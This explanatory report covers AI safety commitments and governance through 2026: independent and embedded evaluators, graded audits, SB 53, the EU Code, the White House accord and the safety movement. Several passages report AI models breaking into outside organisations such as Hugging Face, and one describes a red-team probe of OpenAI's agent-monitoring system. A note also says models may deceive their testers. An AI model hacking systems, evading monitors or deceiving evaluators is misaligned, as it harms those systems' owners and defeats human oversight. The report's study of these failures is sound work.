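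His argument has some force, because publishing methods that speed up AI progress could make AI less safe. It is less convincing for information that would not help a rival build anything. Midway through the project, for instance, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Since OpenAI's disputed promise of 20 per cent for safety research, this split has been one of the figures outsiders would most like somebody to verify.

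Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' behaviour and reported three break-ins at outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a set of records that this search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

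### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed going beyond occasional reviews by having every frontier developer give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to do this whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

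Unlike visiting evaluators, embedded evaluators can watch a model's development, follow decisions as staff make them and talk to employees directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators can verify whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. If such a team had been at OpenAI in June, it might have asked why a test continued after a security tool raised an alarm.

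Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to attack new models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had broken into that summer.

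There is less evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and on 22 October they reported a number of new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified this. The exercise was too short to count as lasting access, and it covered the system only as it stood up to 21 July, two months before Altman's statement. The White House accord has since added a separate promise of outside audits.

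### Who pays, and who may publish?

Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, directly. In the same announcement, it conceded that the money should come from a shared fund or from government, but neither source of funding exists yet. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Yet Anthropic's criteria, published a month later, require evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company.

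Accenture's commercial relationship with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than any money Anthropic pays it. A consultancy that builds its clients' systems on Claude has a reason not to find Claude unsafe. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be well under 1 per cent of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion.

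METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, only access and free use of their models. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need the companies' money, but it still depends on their cooperation. METR itself noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The rules on publication improved over the autumn, though Anthropic kept some control.

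| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part; did neither |
| Assessment of November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Access like an employee's | No veto; can require some redactions |

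Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can no longer block METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives more weight to the company's remaining power to demand that METR remove certain sensitive findings. Both are right, and the November assessment shows how much that power matters, because METR published the conclusion it wanted but readers still could not check it.

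### Secrecy and scarce expertise

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, because an evaluator who works with several of them holds competitors' secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they must refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). This protects the company but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the work. Attackers also target evaluators. Earlier in 2026, they stole one of METR's access keys for publicly available models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

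Qualified people are also hard to find. One small non-profit, METR, has tested OpenAI's models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, attacked both companies' monitoring and run a study at four developers. The companies hire from the same pool of people. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

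For now, each company negotiates its own terms with each evaluator. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A company can therefore advertise an "independent evaluation" that covered very little, and few readers will realize it.

### Graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for fixing this. It proposes that independent auditors check companies' claims about safety and security against confidential evidence, much as accountants check financial statements. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, and compare its conduct with its published policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

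Their central idea is to label each audit by how much confidence it deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers.
- Level 2 requires more confidential information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
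- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

A label of this kind would have helped readers of METR's two autumn reviews. One was based on a single internal document and the other on eleven weeks inside the company, but a headline could accurately call either one an independent review by METR.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings expire when the facts behind them change, because a new model or an update to the surrounding software can make a finding outdated within days. To keep auditors independent, they want disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They want insurers and government buyers to give companies a reason to accept these audits.

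Audits could become a box-ticking exercise, as certification did in the chemical industry. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has supervised American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, and might gain from greater demand for audits. This is a reason to make the supervising body independent of them too.

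### A standards body for the industry

In 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry standards body modelled on FINRA. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a similar authority in September. Hassabis's proposal could work alongside the graded audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, because their body would supervise the auditors and his would set rules for the developers.

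FINRA's design deals with several of the obstacles. Its members pay fees to a common body, so no firm chooses or pays its own examiner, and the examiners can demand records. A shared body for AI could also hire specialists no single evaluator could afford, and apply the same rules on access and publication to every developer.

FINRA's authority comes from federal law, which requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join it. Expulsion puts a firm out of that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. A voluntary AI body could copy FINRA's fees and inspections, but a developer that disliked its findings could resign and keep selling its models.

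## Have voluntary pledges led to law or taken its place?

Voluntary pledges have led to law in some places and taken its place in others. The European Union, California and New York have made the safety framework a legal duty, so companies can be fined for breaking rules they largely wrote themselves. In Washington, President Trump responded to a series of safety failures in September 2026 with new pledges, and by early December Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. There is good evidence that pledges shaped the content of the laws and weaker evidence that they delayed legislation, although companies and politicians have tried to use them to delay it.

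### SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

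Wiener argued that he was asking large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, which they had already promised to do. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. OpenAI thought rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for amendments and, after the legislature made many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

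Three companies that had signed the White House and Seoul pledges opposed a bill that would have made similar promises enforceable. The bill also included annual audits and legal liability, which the companies had never agreed to, so their opposition does not prove bad faith.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then consulted a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state require more transparency from developers and find ways to verify their disclosures.

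### How the safety framework became law

The EU's AI Act has obliged makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to explain how to comply, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

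The Code's safety chapter closely resembles the Seoul commitments. Signatories must write a framework, define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable and not go ahead with a model whose risks are too high. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Code also requires signatories to send the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and usually to have independent evaluators examine the model.

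Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Under the new law, large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't mandate audits, require a shutdown capability or ban dangerous releases.

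Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that it would formalise what leading developers already did. OpenAI had asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53 and drop the ban. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the revised version. However, a campaign fund with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set out to defeat the bill's author, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

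| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who must have a framework | Code signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Large developers, defined much as in California |
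| What they must publish | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to manage the risk | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The framework and reports on new models |
| Reports of serious incidents | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days | To the state, usually within 15 days | To the state, within 72 hours |
| If a company breaks its own framework | It risks a fine for breaching the Act: up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
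| What remains the company's choice | Risk levels and safeguards, which the AI Office can question | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and whether to release | Much the same as in California |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, while the European maximum is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which neither state can do under its new law.

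### What companies can still decide

Under SB 53, a company may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

A voluntary promise can remain outside the law, as Anthropic's commitment to pause did. When the company endorsed SB 53, it warned that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes if no law required them. Five months later, when SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks, Anthropic dropped the commitment. The commitment was part of its voluntary policy, which is separate from its legal framework. Even if the commitment had been in the legal framework, the company could have removed it and explained why.

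SB 53 can still bring in the state when a company appears to break its own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods. California's attorney general can take this dispute to court, whereas a year earlier it would have stayed between the company and the watchdog. Private citizens cannot sue under the law.

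The European system gives officials more information than it gives the public. A signatory can satisfy the Code with a framework that the public has never seen. Mistral signed the Code but still had no public framework in June 2026.

### September 2026

The White House pledges of 2026, like those of 2023, followed months of alarm. After the Hugging Face breach in July, Meta and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own models.

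In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity. Within days Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said development needed to slow down. ABC News reported that Amodei wanted companies and democratic governments to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then to seek agreements with countries such as China. He thought a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest of these to reach, and a speed limit on self-improving AI among the hardest. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, or for an antitrust exemption, to address safety.

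The federal government showed little urgency about regulating AI. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings in mid-September as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Two weeks later Trump had lunch with the chief executives and announced that they had reached an agreement.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

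1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
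4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The text adds that it may "over time" make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations.

The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

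| | White House pledges, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, later sixteen | Six companies |
| Models | Those more powerful than the existing frontier | Frontier models, with no definition in the four layers |
| Stage | Mostly before release | Training and use |
| Role of outsiders | Red-teaming of models | Checks on whether the company's controls work |
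| Board's role | None | Independent committee |
| Public reports | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Not mentioned separately |
| Bias, privacy and marking of AI content | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| Relation to law | Lasts until similar regulation takes effect | May become law "over time" |
| Penalty | None | None |

The accord is stronger on supervision inside companies. The 2023 pledges would have done little about the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. The accord's first layer covers testing and explicitly mentions the problem.

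It is weaker on openness. Researchers could score the 2023 pledges because companies had promised public reports, but the results of the new audits may reach only the companies' boards. The audits are also narrow, so the auditors, like the chemical industry's certifiers, could pass a weak control because it works as designed.

On 4 October Trump announced a follow-up task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. The internal teams and outside auditors must be in place by 31 December 2026, but the controls they are supposed to check are not due until 31 January 2027. LaCasse could not establish what would happen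 to a company that missed either deadline.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain obtained its own pledge the same week, after two months of negotiation that followed King Charles III's meeting with AI companies at Dumfries House. The King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the process. The pledge's ten principles include human control, fairness, prudence, human dignity and protection of the environment. They are broader than the White House accord but do not provide for auditors or committees or set any dates. A few days earlier, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had called for international cooperation on governing AI because he feared the technology was nearing a "tipping point". The principles may support that effort, but they contain little that a government could copy into a statute.

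### Did pledges give legislators a template?

The clearest evidence that voluntary pledges led to law is in the text of California's SB 53. Legislators wrote in its opening findings that developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily as good practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law then required large developers to do what the more careful ones were already doing. Legislators could also see from existing frameworks that compliance was affordable, which made it harder for companies to call the requirement unworkable.

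Pledges explain much less about why governments decided to legislate than about what the laws require. The European Parliament voted for duties on makers of general-purpose models in June 2023, five weeks before the first White House pledges and three months before Anthropic's policy, so Europe would probably have regulated these models anyway. The companies' frameworks supplied a way to turn broad duties about risk into specific ones.

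The 2023 pledges soon led to a federal rule. President Biden's executive order built on them and required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety tests to the government, until Trump rescinded it. California used the same threshold in both of its bills.

The state laws also left out the strongest part of Anthropic's first policy and the Seoul commitments, the rule that some models must not go ahead without adequate safeguards. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act contained a similar rule, but neither state enacted it. The enacted laws support Siméon Campos's prediction that weak policies would become the template for weak laws. The EU Code is a partial exception because its signatories must define unacceptable risk and hold back models that exceed it.

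### Did pledges delay legislation?

People have proposed voluntary rules in place of binding ones at least three times. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted the AI Act to rely on codes of conduct for general-purpose models, with no penalties at first, but the final Act included binding duties and fines. In 2025, OpenAI proposed that California accept the EU Code or a federal testing agreement as proof of compliance. SB 53 as passed did not adopt that proposal in its general form.

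The third case was the White House accord. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" but did not commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill for an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would have set enforceable standards and received new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

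Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill. He said that it gave the board and the department too much power, and that he wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He did not cite the accord as a reason. He said he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

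The dispute over state laws is a better explanation for the delay. In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it. In 2026 the administration still wanted to override state laws, and it wanted no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a summary of the administration's proposals to Congress. Congress was deadlocked before the accord and would probably have stayed so without it, but politicians who preferred to wait could cite the accord as a reason.

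Waiting to legislate can also be sensible. The best argument for it comes from a June 2026 essay in which Amodei explains why he had been wary of early legislation. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape human control, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could easily have required paperwork that protected no one. But if a government waits until the dangers are clear, it may be too late to manage them easily. Pledges can be useful in the meantime as a low-effort way to find out which safeguards work, provided that somebody eventually acts on the results.

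### Is the accord enough?

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented the accord as a finished achievement and said companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two signatories were more modest. Zuckerberg said it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested that the industry's self-imposed rules could guide legislators and perhaps lead to a certificate like those for quality management. Such rules guided California's legislators in roughly this way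 when they wrote SB 53.

Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when so much money is at stake. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves rather than maximise their value. OpenAI postponed its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which partly answers his question. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, had already said in May that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", in a statement that Hardin (2026) published as *White House working group on AI*.

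Older laws already expose the companies to liability. OpenAI, for example, faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer fraud law, which dates from the 1980s.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei has asked for progressively stronger laws as AI has advanced. In 2025 he wanted a national transparency standard, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their safety policies although no federal law required it, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory tests and a government able to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework that month, which would require developers to test for a fixed set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish the findings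 and answer to an agency with power to act.

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a law. Parekh summarises most of the details:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
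- Outside evaluators would work inside companies, much as supervisors do in banks.
- A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without a wait between one model and the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow.
- An agency would hold back models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer.

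The last principle is very close to the pause commitment that Anthropic gave up in February, but it would bind every developer in the country, which addresses Anthropic's objection to stopping alone. Parekh calls the combination of testing and thresholds "something close to a license to train". Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

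Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published an essay the same day that called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they named no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement, so their plan could become another voluntary pledge.

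### Federal law in December 2026

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in public draft by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations.

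The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally. The government could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models caused to others. One company had promised in September to have embedded evaluators, and the idea was in the draft law less than three months later, though the draft would make the evaluators government employees.

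SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim considers a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. Other Republicans have their own plans, and Senator Josh Hawley supports mandatory testing before release. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

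## How have the commitments changed the AI safety movement?

The commitments created a demand for safety research inside the companies, which brought the field jobs, money and influence. They also divided the people who had asked for them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety got Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to sign its statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and in November 2026 it organised a statement against Anthropic. The two sides disagree about whether a careful frontier company makes its rivals safer or mainly makes the AI race look respectable. So far rivals have tended to copy only Anthropic's less demanding safety practices.

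### The theory of the race to the top

The case for working with the companies rests largely on the "race to the top", in which Amodei expects good practice to spread from one company to others. Other developers can adopt safety methods that a company publishes, and detailed risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. A company known for a responsible practice also attracts staff, and sometimes customers and press coverage, which gives its rivals a reason to adopt the practice too. Amodei rejects the idea that a race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

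In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei advises people who disagree with their employer to leave with colleagues they trust and build an alternative. He argues that a working example changes a company's behaviour more than arguing with the boss does. If rivals copy the practice, the pioneer loses its commercial advantage, but he counts that as success. He says it "doesn't matter who wins in the end", as long as companies copy each other's good practices.

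This theory is hard to test because Amodei thinks the effects are strong but mostly implicit, and outsiders rarely learn why a rival changed a policy. It is also convenient for a company that wants to lead, because a company with better models has more influence over the others.

### Which practices spread?

OpenAI published a framework similar to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy within a few months, but Google DeepMind took eight months, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs only when the Seoul deadline fell due. Amodei, who often cites the policy, overstates how quickly they acted when he says in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview, that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit". *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 blog post, points out that similar frameworks do not prove Anthropic's influence, since the companies were all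 under the same regulatory pressure. Anthropic's influence and that pressure overlap, because the British officials who applied some of it had adopted the idea behind Anthropic's policy.

| Practice | What Anthropic did | What rivals did | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published one in September 2023 | Eleven companies followed by March 2025 | Good for OpenAI; hard to separate from government pressure for most others |
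| Written principles for a model's behaviour | Published Claude's constitution in 2023 | OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024 | Plausible |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised them in September 2026 | OpenAI promised to follow | Good for the promise, weak for the practice |
| Delayed release | Held back the first Claude for about six months in 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT that November | None |
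| Trustees who choose directors | Set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No leading rival created one | None |
| Escape clause tied to rivals | Widened its exception in October 2024 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar wording by April 2025 | Timing only |

The practices that spread did little to slow companies down. A company can copy another's framework and still choose its own thresholds, but it may lose customers if it copies a delay. The escape clause suited every developer worried about competition, so companies could copy each other's retreats as easily as their good practices.

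Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models is a recent example of a company delaying a release for safety. Amodei says the company first had the models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime it gave access only to a few partners who defend computer systems against attack. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. By October Anthropic was reporting that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The delay gave defenders some valuable extra months, but one company acting alone could not give them much more. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking tools in September, although OpenAI's own framework and the Hugging Face breach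 are enough to explain them.

Some opponents accept part of the theory. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's approach deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 believes Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to make AI safe, but objects that this lead will probably be less than a month.

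### New work for safety researchers

A company that promises to act when a model can help an amateur make a weapon needs somebody to measure that ability. In April 2025 SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and others published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it, even though each expert answered questions in their own specialities. The result gave companies a reason to strengthen their safeguards, but it also made the test much less useful for showing that a model is safe.

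The frameworks also created a need for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation had written them for decades. Britain's AI Security Institute began adapting them to AI in 2024, and that November Anthropic published three sketches of what a safety case for an ASL-4 model might contain. Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model that can deceive its testers.

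Much of this work takes place in new organisations. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, was founded in 2023, and METR became independent the same year. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's size, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. The commitments cannot account for all of that growth, since ChatGPT made the subject far more prominent in the same years.

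Researchers who write tests for companies have less time for the older problem of giving AI the right goals, and measuring a danger does not reduce it. But without measurements, researchers could not have told any company when to stop. Anthropic's experience supports both points. Its tests led it to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, but within a year the tests had become too easy to be very informative.

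### Jobs and money

For years the movement helped fund the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and later investments in Anthropic were much larger. Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier invested in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of effective altruism's biggest donors, invested about $500 million in Anthropic the next year.

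*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The company grew from nearly 1,000 staff in late 2024 to more than 5,000 in November 2026, and only some of them work on safety. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

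Some people in the movement thought it should stop supplying staff to the companies. In July 2024, critics asked 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity close to effective altruism, to remove OpenAI from its job board. The charity kept listing OpenAI's safety and security jobs because it thought people in those jobs could still do good.

Money may now flow from AI companies to the safety movement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic recently made a 5 per cent stock contribution to a public benefit fund. If that means 5 per cent of the whole company, it was worth about $75 billion at the valuation in Anthropic's November share sale, or 2,500 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Even a small part of that could make up most of the funding for AI safety research.

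### The departures from OpenAI

In 2024 many of OpenAI's safety researchers gave up on changing the company from the inside. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. Ilya Sutskever founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion that September. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left in April after losing confidence in OpenAI's leaders. In August he told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained.

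Kokotajlo's departure also revealed a hidden contract term. On 17 May Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed it would cost about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within a week the company was releasing former employees from the terms. Employees are often the only people who can see that a company has broken a safety promise, so its promises are harder to check when employees agree not to criticise it.

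Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements but stopped that summer. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that the company had concealed the terms and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI. If that is right, a scandal at OpenAI led Anthropic to improve its practice, without anyone setting a good example first.

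On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names. The signatories asked companies not to use non-disparagement terms against criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks from AI were unregulated. Such laws might not protect an employee who reported a broken voluntary commitment, for example. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was important. California's SB 53 later gave employees some of this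 protection by law.

Former employees also continued to hold OpenAI to its founding promises. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a court to let them argue against the company's plan to end control by its non-profit. OpenAI dropped the plan the following month under pressure from two attorneys general.

### From persuasion to protest

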